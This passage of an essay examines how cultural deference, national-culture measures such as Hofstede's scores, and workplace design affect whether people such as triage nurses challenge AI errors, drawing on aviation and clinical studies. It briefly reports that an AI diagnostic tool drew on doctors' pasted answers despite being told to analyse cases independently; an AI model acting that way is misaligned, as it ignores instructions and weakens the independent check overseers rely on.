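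The NTSB instead blamed the crew for managing their fuel badly and failing to communicate the emergency, and named unclear terminology as a contributing cause. Boeing's own bulletins told crews with very little fuel to request "priority handling". An Avianca captain testified that Boeing's training had given the airline's instructors the impression that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. The controllers said they would respond immediately to "Mayday", "Pan, pan, pan" or "emergency", but that "priority" did not require any specific response. The first officer may have believed he had already used the strongest word available.

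That doesn't explain everything. Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, objected that pilots already had standard words for danger and that this crew had failed to use them. The captain had even used the right word when he told the first officer what to say. Deference to the captain doesn't explain this well either, because a deferential first officer would have repeated the captain's words. He may have been deferring to the controllers, which would fit his "please" and "thank you", but pilots say such things on uneventful flights too. The NTSB thought that the captain didn't notice the omission because his English was limited.

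Whatever its cause, the misunderstanding lasted because each side saw the other respond. An overseer's warning about AI can be misunderstood in the same way. If a nurse notices that a triage tool makes mistakes with sweating patients but reports only that it "seems a bit off today", a technician may assume she means a slow screen, restart the tool and tell her that it's working again. Both would then think that the problem she reported had been fixed.

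### When an AI writes the warning

Many people now let an AI draft their emails, which could include a warning to a manager about a fault. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied how such drafts change the way people write to a boss. They analysed emails in which 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, writing in their own language, asked a favour of, refused a task from or disagreed with an imaginary supervisor they had supposedly known for years.

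Each person wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft available and one with an indirect draft. Participants could edit the drafts or ignore them. The researchers then counted the signs of indirectness in every 100 words, such as apologies, hedges and phrases like "would it be possible to". Without AI, Japanese participants used significantly more of these than Americans. The table shows how the count changed with each draft:

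| | With a direct draft | With an indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Japanese participants** | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| **American participants** | −0.53 | +4.90 |

An AI draft can make a warning blunter or softer. In the disagreement task, the boss had changed how a team collected data partway through a project. One American, writing alone, told the boss what the team needed to do: "I think we need to stick to our basics and revert changes." Another, who had the indirect AI draft, apologised for the inconvenience and asked whether it would be possible to reconsider "the timing and procedure of the change".

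Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have most influence when their style clashes with the writer's culture. A simpler explanation is that participants kept most of what the AI gave them. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. If people send nearly the same text whatever their own habits, those whose habits differ most from it will show the largest change. The Japanese participants did resist the direct draft a little, keeping less of it (87%) than of the indirect one (90%).

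The researchers generated drafts with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and chose those that differed most in style, so the changes are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use. Across all the drafts, Japanese prompts produced more indirect text than English prompts, with 10.5 signs of indirectness per 100 words compared with 7.8. A Japanese nurse who asks for a draft in Japanese may therefore get something closer to her own style than the direct draft in the experiment. If she works in English for an international company, she may get something blunter.

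Nobody in the experiment played the boss, so it can't show whether softer emails were harder to understand. Three apologies do no harm if the writer says in the next sentence that the tool has missed four heart attacks. Counting polite phrases also doesn't show whether a draft left out the fault, the evidence or the request, omissions that would matter more than tone in a report of an AI error. A blunter email isn't always better either, because a Japanese manager who feels insulted may focus on the insult.

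Drafts might also help by getting people to write at all. When they had the choice, 97% of the Japanese participants asked for a draft both times, compared with 64% of the Americans. Someone who finds it painful to word a criticism of her boss may find it easier to send one a machine wrote. The experiment could not test this because every participant had to write an email.

### Correcting a chatbot and taking its advice

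If the overseer is correcting the AI itself, W should be close to zero, and Brown and Levinson's theory predicts that she will be blunt. People may still carry over their habits from talking to other people. A nurse might type "Isn't he a bit grey for Level III?" to a chatbot because that is how she would put it to a doctor.

The chatbot then has to work out whether this is a question, a new symptom or a correction, and the usual form of a polite correction differs between languages. Researchers could test how well a chatbot does this by giving it the same correction at all six levels of directness in several languages and counting how often it fixes the error. They would also need to hint at errors that aren't there, to identify a chatbot that changes its answer at every hint.

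Politeness also affects advice from machines to people. Rau, Li and Li (2009) tested a robot that made recommendations either explicitly or implicitly, and found that Chinese participants were more willing than German participants to accept the implicit ones. Similarly, Wang and colleagues (2010) found that Chinese and American participants were more likely to change their decisions when a robot's style matched the norms of their own culture.

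This creates a difficulty for anyone who designs an AI system for overseers in several countries. Adapting its tone to local manners may make people more willing to take its advice, but they may also accept its wrong advice more readily. If a triage tool suggests Level III for the man with indigestion, a tone that suits local manners doesn't make the suggestion more likely to be right.

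## Is national culture the right explanation?

Matching a triage tool's tone to local manners makes sense only if a nurse's nationality is a good guide to her manners. Much of the research on deference relies on a similar assumption. A researcher looks up a country's power distance score, studies some people from that country and attributes their behavior to national culture. This assumes that a person's nationality predicts her attitudes and that her attitudes predict her behavior, and either assumption can be wrong.

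### From a country to a person

The first step risks the ecological fallacy of judging individuals by their group. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using the 1930 US census. Immigrants were slightly more likely than other people to be illiterate, with a correlation of 0.12 among individuals, but state averages gave the opposite impression. States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, with a correlation of −0.53 across the 48 states, because immigrants tended to settle where most other people could read.

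Hospitals in high power distance countries might report fewer AI errors because they have fewer nurses per patient, not because their nurses are more deferential. In that case, the most deferential nurses in each country could report as many errors as their colleagues do.

Nationality is a better guide to a person's values when more of the variation in values lies between countries. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework, covering 32 countries and regions. It found that 16% to 21% of the variation lay between countries and the rest within them.

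Country probably explains a smaller share of the variation among individuals. Taras and colleagues had only the average for each sample, and averaging a hundred people cancels out most of the differences among them. Hofstede himself calculated that country accounted for 4.2% of the variation in individual answers, and Gerhart and Fang, who reanalysed his data in 2005, put it at 1% to 7%. Those figures may be too low, because a single answer is a poor measure of a person's attitude.

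Suppose that deference follows a bell curve, and that one country is one standard deviation above the average country and another is one standard deviation below it. The table compares the two if country accounts for 20% or 4.2% of the variation between people.

| | Country accounts for 20% | Country accounts for 4.2% |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that a random person from the more deferential country is more deferential than a random person from the other** | 76% | 62% |
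| **People in the more deferential country who are in the world's most deferential tenth** | 18% | 14% |
| **People in the less deferential country who are in that tenth** | 3% | 6% |

A manager who guessed from nationality which of two nurses was more deferential would be wrong for about one pair in four in the first case, and more than one in three in the second. The difference between countries matters more to someone responsible for thousands of nurses, because very deferential people are at least twice as common in one country as in the other.

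Country is even more weakly linked to behavior than to attitudes, because attitudes only partly predict behavior. Suppose nurses' power distance correlates at 0.3 with how rarely they override a tool. If country accounts for 20% of the variation in power distance, and affects overrides only through power distance, the correlation between country and overrides is √0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.13. Country would then account for less than 2% of the variation in how often nurses override the tool.

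*Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), by the management scholar Brendan McSweeney, argues that writers on national culture often commit a stronger, causal version of the fallacy. They infer from a country's high score that a person from that country is deferential, and then treat national culture as the cause of what she did, leaving no room for other influences or her own choice. Some accounts of Korean Air's crashes do this when they attribute a first officer's hint to his nationality without considering how tired he was or what the captain had just said.

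### What is wrong with Hofstede's scores?

McSweeney attacked Hofstede's scores in 2002. The surveys collected about 117,000 questionnaires, but in 15 countries fewer than 200 people took part. In Pakistan, 37 IBM employees answered the first survey and 70 the second. IBM staff were also an unusual group, and probably more unusual in a poor country around 1970 than in the United States. A gap between two countries' scores might therefore partly reflect whom IBM hired.

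Hofstede replied that he never meant the scores to describe individuals. He had compared people who did similar jobs for the same company to try to hold everything but nationality constant. He had also checked the scores against other surveys, some with representative national samples, and against national statistics such as income per head and income inequality, and counted about 90 significant correlations.

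With so many correlations, the scores are unlikely to be mostly noise. But the correlations all compare countries, so they do not help predict what one nurse will do. Also, if rich countries have lower power distance, it is hard to separate the effects of deference from the effects of income. The regressions of air accidents had the same problem.

The published power distance scores are also old. Taras and colleagues found that power distance has been falling around the world. Because it has fallen faster in some countries than in others, the old scores may no longer rank countries correctly. The students in Chien's drone experiment, for instance, ranked their three countries differently from the published scores.

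A country can contain several cultures. Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Critics of country scores sometimes group different cultures together too. Taras and colleagues had so little data from Africa that they treated every country there except South Africa as a single region.

#### Merritt's pilots

The best evidence for the scores comes from aviation. Ashleigh Merritt, a psychologist who had worked with Helmreich, tested whether Hofstede's results held in another profession, using answers from 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries. Hofstede's own questions and formulas worked less well than a freer choice of questions on the same themes. With the freer choice, the pilots' national averages correlated with Hofstede's scores at 0.87 for power distance, 0.96 for individualism, 0.75 for masculinity and 0.68 for uncertainty avoidance.

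A correlation of 0.87 means that Hofstede's scores account for about three-quarters of the variation between the pilots' national averages. That is a strong match for two professions surveyed decades apart, and it counts against the view that the scores describe only IBM. The correlation can be this high even though only a small share of the variation among individuals lies between countries, because national averages leave out the differences among pilots within each country.

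The figure probably overstates the agreement a little, since a researcher choosing among many questions can more easily find some that fit 19 known scores. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between countries. Chan and Harris (2019) point out in *Third-Culture Kid Pilots and Multi-Cultural Identity Effects on Pilots’ Attitudes* that Merritt's pilots had higher power distance scores than Hofstede's IBM staff, but the scores varied less from country to country. A profession can bring members from different countries closer together without changing how the countries rank.

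### The setting as an explanation

Merritt concluded that national culture influences behaviour in the cockpit, but her data came from a questionnaire. In *Culture and Flight Deck Operations*, a paper for Boeing, Hutchins, Holder and Pérez (2002) objected that research of this kind lacked matching observations of what pilots do in flight.

*What Do Cultural Dimensions Reveal about Flight Deck Operations?* (Mumaw and Holder, 2002) summarises the dispute between two views of culture. In the first, which Hutchins and colleagues call essentialism, people acquire a culture early in life and carry it into everything they do. In the second, contextualism, people work out what to do from the resources around them. On a flight deck, these might include checklists, instruments, colleagues and company rules.

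Suppose the Shanghai triage nurse overrides her tool in the afternoon, when an experienced colleague is sitting beside her, but accepts the same kind of recommendation at three in the morning, when overriding it would mean waking a short-tempered consultant. A contextualist would explain the difference by the colleague, the hour and the consultant. An essentialist could call her deferential because she is Chinese, but that alone wouldn't explain why she overrides the tool in the afternoon.

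Several findings fit this view. In Fischer and Orasanu's experiments, first officers worded corrections more directly when the risk was high. Filipino pilots are among the readiest to accept an autocratic captain. But Chan and Harris cite earlier work by Helmreich and Merritt in which Filipino crews overcame this by treating the captain as the father of a family instead of a distant commander. These crews used one part of their culture to counter the effects of another, which no one could predict from a single score for the Philippines.

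Hutchins's group also tested their idea that pilots draw on shared beliefs when they answer questionnaires. For *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, they listed the beliefs that kept coming up in their interviews, such as the idea that automation makes pilots lazy, and used them to predict how answers to ten survey questions would be distributed among pilots at another airline. For example, they expected answers to split into two camps where the common beliefs conflicted. Nine of the ten predictions were right.

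Nine successful predictions out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had already seen the survey results when they made the predictions, and they counted a "slight" split as a success.

Contextualism can explain any behaviour after the fact, so it is only useful if researchers say beforehand which feature of the setting will matter. Settings also differ between countries. If Danish law protects nurses who override a tool and Malaysian law does not, Danish nurses may override more often because of the law rather than their upbringing.

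### Do national differences survive in one profession?

Researchers who emphasise national culture can reply that airline pilots have unusually similar aircraft, procedures and training. If pilots' attitudes still differ by country, then nationality still influences them despite the shared job.

Merritt and Helmreich (1996), in *Human Factors on the Flight Deck*, gave 20 questions about teamwork to pilots from the United States, the Philippines and Taiwan and to flight attendants from the United States and six Asian countries and territories. One pattern of answers, which combined high power distance with collectivism, was typical of all eight Asian groups. In that respect, Taiwanese pilots resembled Taiwanese flight attendants more than they resembled American pilots.

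*Difference in attitudes toward Crew Resource Management based on nationality* (Zurman, Hoffmann and Ruff-Stahl, 2019) surveyed a single NATO unit whose surveillance aircraft carry crews from 15 nations, so the respondents also shared an employer. Answers differed significantly by nationality on three of five questions about topics such as teamwork and accepting criticism, but the differences did not follow the nations' scores on Hofstede's dimensions. An instructor in that unit would have reason to expect Italian and Norwegian crew members to differ, but could not use the scores to predict how.

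### Nation, profession and employer

Occupation may matter more than nationality. Taras and colleagues sorted their samples into seven occupational groups: workers, clerks, professionals, middle managers, top managers, students and graduate students. Grouping people this way accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, while grouping them by 32 countries and regions accounted for about a fifth.

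The seven groups are mostly levels of a hierarchy, not professions. A nurse and a pilot would probably both count as professionals, so the comparison is little help in judging whether nurses are more deferential than pilots. But it suggests that a hospital porter and a hospital director in the same city may differ more in their attitudes to authority than two directors in different countries.

The exact percentages are hard to rely on. Taras and colleagues also report that economic freedom accounted for nearly half of the variation in power distance, more than twice as much as country did. But economic freedom is a property of countries, so sorting countries into six bands should normally explain less of the variation than keeping them separate. The result could still be right if freedom and deference changed greatly over the years, or if the merged regions hid large differences.

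Employers also differ widely. Helmreich and colleagues found that pilots at two airlines had very different expectations of how management would treat their safety suggestions. At the airline with the more hopeful pilots, 85% said they knew the correct channel for safety questions, compared with 57% at the other. However, Helmreich and colleagues do not say where the two airlines were based, so national differences could explain part of the gap.

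Gerhart (2008), in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?*, reviewed broader evidence and concluded that differences between countries explain less than half of the variation in organisations' cultures. National culture explains less than half of that share, since countries also differ in their laws, trade unions and labour markets. A Malaysian hospital can therefore be considerably less hierarchical than the average Malaysian workplace.

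#### Pilots raised between cultures

To hold the employer constant, Chan and Harris surveyed 106 pilots at one large Hong Kong airline in 2018. Of these, 47 had Western backgrounds, 21 had Asian backgrounds, and 38 were what they call third-culture kids, who had spent a significant part of childhood outside their parents' culture, had parents from two cultures, or had attended an international school. The groups were based on how pilots described their own backgrounds, not on their passports.

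| | Western | Raised between cultures | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power distance, by Hofstede's formula** | 62.6 | 48.5 | 26.3 |
| **Acceptance of an autocratic captain (1 to 5)** | 1.79 | 1.85 | 2.11 |
| **Preference for automation (1 to 5)** | 2.82 | 3.13 | 3.29 |
| **Reliance on automation (1 to 5)** | 3.28 | 3.33 | 3.25 |
| **"My company expects me to always use automation" (1 to 5)** | 3.28 | 3.53 | 4.30 |

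Hofstede's formula gave the Western pilots the highest power distance scores and the Asian pilots the lowest, the reverse of what most research would predict. But the Asian pilots were the most willing to accept an autocratic captain. Two standard measures of much the same attitude put the same 106 people in opposite orders, so a researcher who had used only one would have reached a confident conclusion about culture that the other contradicted.

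The differences over captains were small, too. All three groups rejected autocratic captains on average, and background accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the answers.

Pilots raised between cultures answered questions about captains almost the same way Western pilots did, although 18 of the 38 were ethnically Asian. Chan and Harris think Western-style schooling may explain this. Grouping the pilots by passport or ethnicity would have hidden the similarity.

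The statement about the company's expectations is the most relevant to AI. All the pilots had the same employer, yet Asian pilots were far more convinced that it expected them to use automation at all times. Chan and Harris interpret this as a cultural difference in how pilots perceive the company's wishes, but the Asian pilots may simply have had more of the company's training on when to use automation. In their sample, only 14% of the Asian pilots had previously flown for another airline, compared with 94% of the Western pilots, so most of the Asian pilots had learned the job from this company.

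Just 106 of the airline's 3,275 pilots responded, so the three groups may not be typical even of that airline.

### What else could make overseers differ between countries?

A study that finds more unchallenged AI errors in one country than in another has to exclude at least five explanations besides deference.

| | How it could look like deference | How a study could deal with it |
|---|---|---|
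| **Experience with AI** | People new to a tool do not know its typical errors and let them pass | Train everyone to the same level of accuracy and record earlier use |
| **The AI's quality in the local language** | The tool makes more errors in Turkish, or clumsy wording hides them | Give everyone the same errors and test bilingual staff in both languages |
| **Pay and job security** | Staff on short contracts avoid trouble with any boss | Compare people on similar contracts and vary what the boss can do to them |
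| **Workload** | Staff with less time per case check less | Set the time per case and vary it at random |
| **Questionnaire habits** | Some groups agree with most statements or avoid the ends of a scale | Count overrides and reports, and have everyone rate the same fictional employees |

Causes other than national culture could easily have affected the aviation surveys. Chan and Harris note that the research linking national culture to pilots' liking for automation covered 36 airlines and 13 types of aircraft in 23 countries. Pilots whose aircraft had poor automation may have disliked it for that reason.

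Differences in the quality of an AI tool's output across languages can confound an experiment on deference, but they also cause real problems at work. If researchers translate every output carefully, they learn whether Turkish nurses defer more than American nurses, but not how many errors Turkish nurses miss when they use the tool without those translations.

Researchers can check whether two groups use a questionnaire's rating scale the same way by asking everyone to rate the same fictional employee. For example, participants read about a nurse who always does what her manager wants and rate how deferential she is. If Japanese participants give her 3 out of 5 and Americans give her 5, the two groups are using the scale differently, and the researchers can adjust participants' ratings of themselves.

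### A study that could separate the causes

An international hospital group would be a good place for the study, because nurses of several nationalities work in each of its hospitals. Every nurse would review the same 100 cases with the same AI recommendations, 20 of which would be wrong. For half of the cases, chosen at random, only the researchers would see the nurse's decisions. For the other half, the nurse's head of department would first praise the tool and then see every override.

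The useful measure is how much each nurse changes between the two halves. Her experience with AI, her command of the language and her skill at triage are the same in both, so they should largely cancel out. Suppose the results for two nationalities were:

| | Wrong recommendations overridden in private | Wrong recommendations overridden when the boss sees | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nationality A** | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
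| **Nationality B** | 55% | 53% | −2 points |

The nurses from A recognise more errors but hold back in front of the boss, while the nurses from B mostly have trouble recognising errors. Without the private cases, researchers would see only that the two groups override about equally often, and might conclude that they are equally deferential. The researchers would also check the correct recommendations, because if deference is the cause, nurses from A should override fewer of those too when the boss is watching.

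Job security still affects this comparison, because a nurse who could lose her contract has more to fear when the boss sees her overrides. For some nurses, the observer could therefore be a doctor from another hospital who is as senior as the boss but has no influence over their careers. If these nurses hold back just as much in front of that doctor, respect for rank is a better explanation than fear for their jobs.

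Comparing hospitals would help separate the effect of nationality from that of the employer. If Filipino nurses hold back in Manila, Dubai and London alike, they probably brought the habit with them. If nurses of every nationality hold back in Dubai and none do in London, the cause is more likely to be the hospital or local employment law. Nurses who move abroad may be bolder than those who stay at home, so the comparison would also need to include nurses who have never left.

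Within each nationality, the nurses who score highest on power distance should change most when the boss is watching. If they do not, something other than power distance is holding people back. To test whether national power distance explains the gaps between countries, the study would also need many nationalities. With 30, a correlation of about 0.36 between a country's power distance score and its nurses' average change would be statistically significant, but with five, the correlation would have to be almost 0.9.

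## Should oversight be designed differently in different cultures?

The changes the hospital group makes after such a study should depend on whether nurses miss the tool's errors or see them but keep quiet in front of the boss. Most measures that researchers and regulators propose address only one of these problems. Few people have tested them in workplaces with strong norms about authority, so their effects there are largely inferred.

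### Helping overseers see the error

#### Judging before the AI's answer appears

A nurse who sees the tool's recommendation of Level III before she has looked properly at the patient may start from that level and adjust too little. She can avoid this by entering her own level first.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last case, a supposed AI contradicted the testimony. Of the participants who judged this case before seeing the AI's answer, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the answer first.

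Most of the benefit then disappeared when the first group saw the AI's wrong answer and could confirm or change it. Only 43% chose the right verdict, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, and the difference was not significant. Across both groups, only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's answer outright, while 67 settled on "medium", halfway between the AI and the witnesses. A nurse who first thinks Level II, sees Level IV and enters Level III would be making the same compromise.

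Among doctors, judging a case before consulting an AI made little difference to overall scores. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who wrote their own assessment first scored 82%, and those who consulted the AI first scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who judged first scored 8.9 percentage points lower. But the AI did very well on these cases on its own, so the trial shows little about what happens when the AI is wrong.

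Everett and colleagues also noticed a flaw in the procedure. Doctors pasted their own assessment into the chat along with the case, and although the researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently, the transcripts suggested that it drew on the doctor's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns of the same influence. The software should therefore withhold the nurse's entry from the AI until the AI has produced its own recommendation, so that she gets an independent second opinion.

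Other attempts to make people think first have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three such interventions did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Where deference is strong, a nurse who enters Level II may change her answer after seeing the tool's Level III, because her supervisor reads the list of disagreements. Her first entry is still useful because it shows that she had recognised the problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for changes from right to wrong. The software could also keep the nurse's level unless she changes it, so that deferring to the tool takes an extra step.

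#### Giving reasons for agreeing

Many organisations ask overseers for a reason only when they reject the AI's output. Also asking for a reason when they accept it makes accepting no easier than rejecting, and may lead them to look at the output again.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at an American university. Students wrote a short research proposal, and an AI gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers deliberately made four suggestions sound and four flawed, for example by citing an invented theory. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the others also wrote a brief reason.

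| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed suggestions accepted** | 65% | 41% |
| **Sound suggestions accepted** | 81% | 86% |

These percentages give a discrimination score, d′, of about 0.5 without reasons and 1.3 with them. So the students became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and did not simply reject more of everything. This suggests that reasons could help overseers who miss errors. It is weaker evidence that they would help overseers who are afraid to point errors out, since the exercise was anonymous and no superior had recommended the AI.

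Many of the reasons were thin. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", and some gave identical reasons for rejecting all four. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a formality or make people stick to a mistaken first opinion. In a deferential team, "the department uses this tool" could become the standard reason for agreeing. Writing reasons also takes time, and triage nurses have little of it. A hospital could ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases and have someone read them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly suggests auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

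#### Planting known errors

An employer can also mix wrong outputs in with the real ones and count how many its staff catch. This keeps people alert and measures oversight directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A hospital that relied on its senior staff's experience would have underestimated how many errors they miss.

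Asking people how well they are doing is a poor substitute for measuring it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested 36 people who supervised an AI agent as it wrote programs. They were often very confident even as they missed defects that caused no visible failure.

Airports already use planted errors. In a system called Threat Image Projection, software inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of travellers' bags, then tells the screener that the picture was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such tests also help people find real targets, which they tend to miss when targets are rare.

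In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-shaped figures, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. They found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either half or all of which contained a T. False alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each target appeared in the added displays. Nurses who practise on planted heart attack cases may therefore get better at catching missed heart attacks but not at catching missed infections.

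Becker and colleagues think the added displays helped by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback itself. *When experience does not promote expertise* likewise found that people still missed rare fake identity cards when they received feedback.

The planted errors also have to look real. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners recognise some of the inserted images as artificial, or notice threats where no terrorist would put them. This is especially a problem in a deferential workplace, where a nurse who can identify the tests may reject those to satisfy her boss and leave the real errors alone to avoid upsetting him. If she can't tell them apart, she has to challenge the real errors too in order to pass the tests.

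Good planted errors may also make it easier for staff to object. "This might be one of the test cases" is a polite way to question a tool the head of department chose, because it doesn't accuse anybody of a mistake. But if managers use the results to punish people, staff will probably see the tests as traps and warn each other about them. Hospitals should also use past or simulated patients for the tests, so that nobody waits too long because of a planted error.

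### Helping overseers act on it

#### Making challenge an order

People who accept hierarchy will probably be more willing to challenge an AI tool if someone at the top orders them to. For example, a hospital director could tell every nurse who uses an AI triage tool: "If you think a patient is more urgent than the tool's rating, enter your own level. You do not need permission." A nurse who follows this rule is obeying her superiors, so she no longer has to decide whether overriding the tool is presumptuous.

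The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Cross-checks in cockpits work in the same way, but airlines introduced them together with many other changes, so their effect is hard to isolate. In a hospital, the director may order nurses to challenge the tool while the head of department visibly disapproves. A deferential nurse will probably follow the head of department, who works more closely with her and writes her appraisal. And if the director requires five challenges a week from every nurse, each will submit five regardless of how many mistakes the tool makes.

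#### Scripts that escalate

A script gives people words for a challenge and tells them what to do if nobody responds. If the nurse needs a doctor's approval, hers could have three steps:

1. "He's grey and sweating, and the tool has him at Level III."
2. "We need to move him up to Level II."
3. "I'm moving him to Level II now and calling the consultant."

The first sentence gives the reason, the second names the action, and the third does not depend on the doctor's agreement. Because everyone learns the same words, the doctor can't easily take them as a personal attack and the doctor knows which step comes next. American pilots in Fischer and Orasanu's study rated "we need to" above a command, so the second sentence might offend less than an order.

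The third step is the important one because the junior can take it alone. Without it, a script may only produce a better record of the warnings. At Mangalore, Ahluwalia called for a go-around three times, but the airline had not made clear whether he could start one himself. Strong deference could also keep a nurse from going past the first sentence, especially if she has to judge when to go further. With a time limit, such as one minute without an answer, she would not have to make that judgement.

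*Cultural Dynamics in Next-Generation Cockpit Design* (Henneberry, Ziakkas and colleagues, 2026) proposes cockpit displays with reminders to cross-check, checklists on which both pilots can note concerns, and an AI that turns indirect remarks into standard phrases. In a simulator trial with a sample of 12 and six language backgrounds, challenges between crew members rose by 28%.

The trial is too small to show much, and the paper reports no significance tests. The researchers changed many features at once, so nobody can tell which ones helped. They also don't report how many of the extra challenges were correct. An AI that rephrases hints could also cause problems, because people sometimes hint so that they can back down. If a nurse says only that the man looks grey and the software announces that she requests Level II, she may say less next time.

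#### Confidential reporting

A confidential channel lets a nurse report a fault without her head of department learning who reported it. This mainly helps people who keep quiet out of fear. Knoll and colleagues found that silence in countries with higher power distance was associated more with resignation and protecting others than with fear, so confidentiality alone might help less there than a designer would expect.

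Staff who don't report faults because they expect nothing to change need evidence that reports lead to action. The hospital could publish a monthly list of reported faults and what the developer did about each, without names. Staff who want to spare a colleague might report more if the form asked only what the tool did wrong, and not who accepted its recommendation. In a department with six nurses, though, everyone may guess who wrote a report about Tuesday's night shift. A reporting channel shared by several hospitals would protect staff better.

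#### Training the people who listen

The head of department may do more to improve oversight than any form or script. Huang and colleagues' survey and the cockpit transcripts both suggest that staff in more hierarchical countries need to know beforehand that their bosses want to hear bad news.

A deferential nurse may regard a general invitation to "speak freely" as politeness, so it probably isn't enough. The head of department could say that the AI tool underrated four patients last month and ask each nurse for one recommendation from this week that looked wrong. She should give her own opinion of the tool last, since some nurses will repeat it if they hear it first. Afterwards she has to tell the nurses what happened to their concerns.

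This kind of training can be worse than none if leaders learn the phrases without the behaviour. A nurse who accepts an invitation to criticise and then receives a bad appraisal will not accept another, and neither will her colleagues. Employers can check how leaders respond by, for instance, counting how many reports received an answer within a week.

### Changing how the AI gives advice

Some designers want the AI to sound less certain. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance when people looked up information. A message such as "I'm not sure, but this may be Level III" could give a nurse who respects the tool a reason to check, but it would do little for a nurse who already knows the answer and worries about her supervisor. The wording also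 has to match the tool's actual accuracy, or staff will learn to ignore it.

An AI can also abstain, giving no recommendation when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with severe breathing problems. On the decisions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians without AI chose the right treatment 62% of the time. When they saw the AI's wrong predictions, accuracy fell to 50%. Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" recovered part of the loss.

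But clinicians who saw this message also left more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians who worked without AI did. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. Perhaps some took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The experiment's design also favored abstention, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, while a real system has to estimate when it is wrong.

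Abstention can also change how people respond to the advice they do get. Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 people decisions about personal finance. For some participants, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two. Among people who considered themselves skilled with money, abstention raised acceptance of this advice from 38% to 53%. Among the others, acceptance went from 73% to 68%, a drop that was not significant.

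All the advice in that experiment was good, so the self-rated experts were right to accept more of it. With a less reliable AI, the same change might increase over-reliance. In a deferential workplace, a nurse who gets no recommendation may also wait for a doctor instead of deciding herself. A hospital that wants its tool to abstain should therefore say who decides in those cases and how quickly.

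A third idea is to present the AI as a junior colleague, which should help people who follow it because they think it outranks them. Gall and Stanton's experiment suggests that a label is a weak way to do this, since participants hardly noticed whether their artificial teammate was a subordinate or a superior. If the hospital's director has announced the tool at a ceremony, calling it an "assistant" on the screen probably won't lower its standing much, and giving nurses the job of grading its work might do more.

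### How airlines train multinational crews

Airlines face this design problem too. Crew resource management (CRM) had uneven results when airlines exported it unchanged, but tailoring training to each pilot's nationality is impractical at Avion Express, where a captain may fly with a colleague of a different nationality every week. Pierobon reports that the airline's instructors present crews with real-life scenarios and watch how they behave, for instance whether they make decisions alone or coordinate as a team.

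For the triage nurse, the equivalent behaviours might be to look at the patient before looking at the screen, enter her own triage level when she disagrees, give the reason in one sentence, and report recurring errors. An instructor can assess all of these without an opinion about Filipino or Danish character. A nurse from any country who never reports recurring errors needs help with that.

The airlines do pay some attention to culture. Avion Express's training discusses cultural differences, and Air New Zealand encourages crews to talk about theirs before a flight. Avion Express also tailors its crews by country, but for a need it can check. It tries to put a Spanish-speaking pilot on flights to Spanish-speaking countries because ground staff there often speak little English.

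### Buyers in Europe and Southeast Asia

*Trust by design in AI-augmented procurement systems* (Mejri and Skhiri, 2026) seems to support different designs for different regions. Mejri and Skhiri studied AI systems that help companies negotiate with suppliers, for instance by suggesting prices. They conducted 36 interviews in six organisations, then surveyed 238 professionals in the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) between March and July 2024.

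They asked how much respondents trusted the AI, whether they could understand its recommendations, and whether the system kept people involved, for example with human review and the power to override. The table shows how strongly each feature went with trust, where 0 would mean no relationship:

| | EU | ASEAN |
|---|---|---|
| **Understandable recommendations** | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| **Human involvement** | 0.47 | 0.61 |

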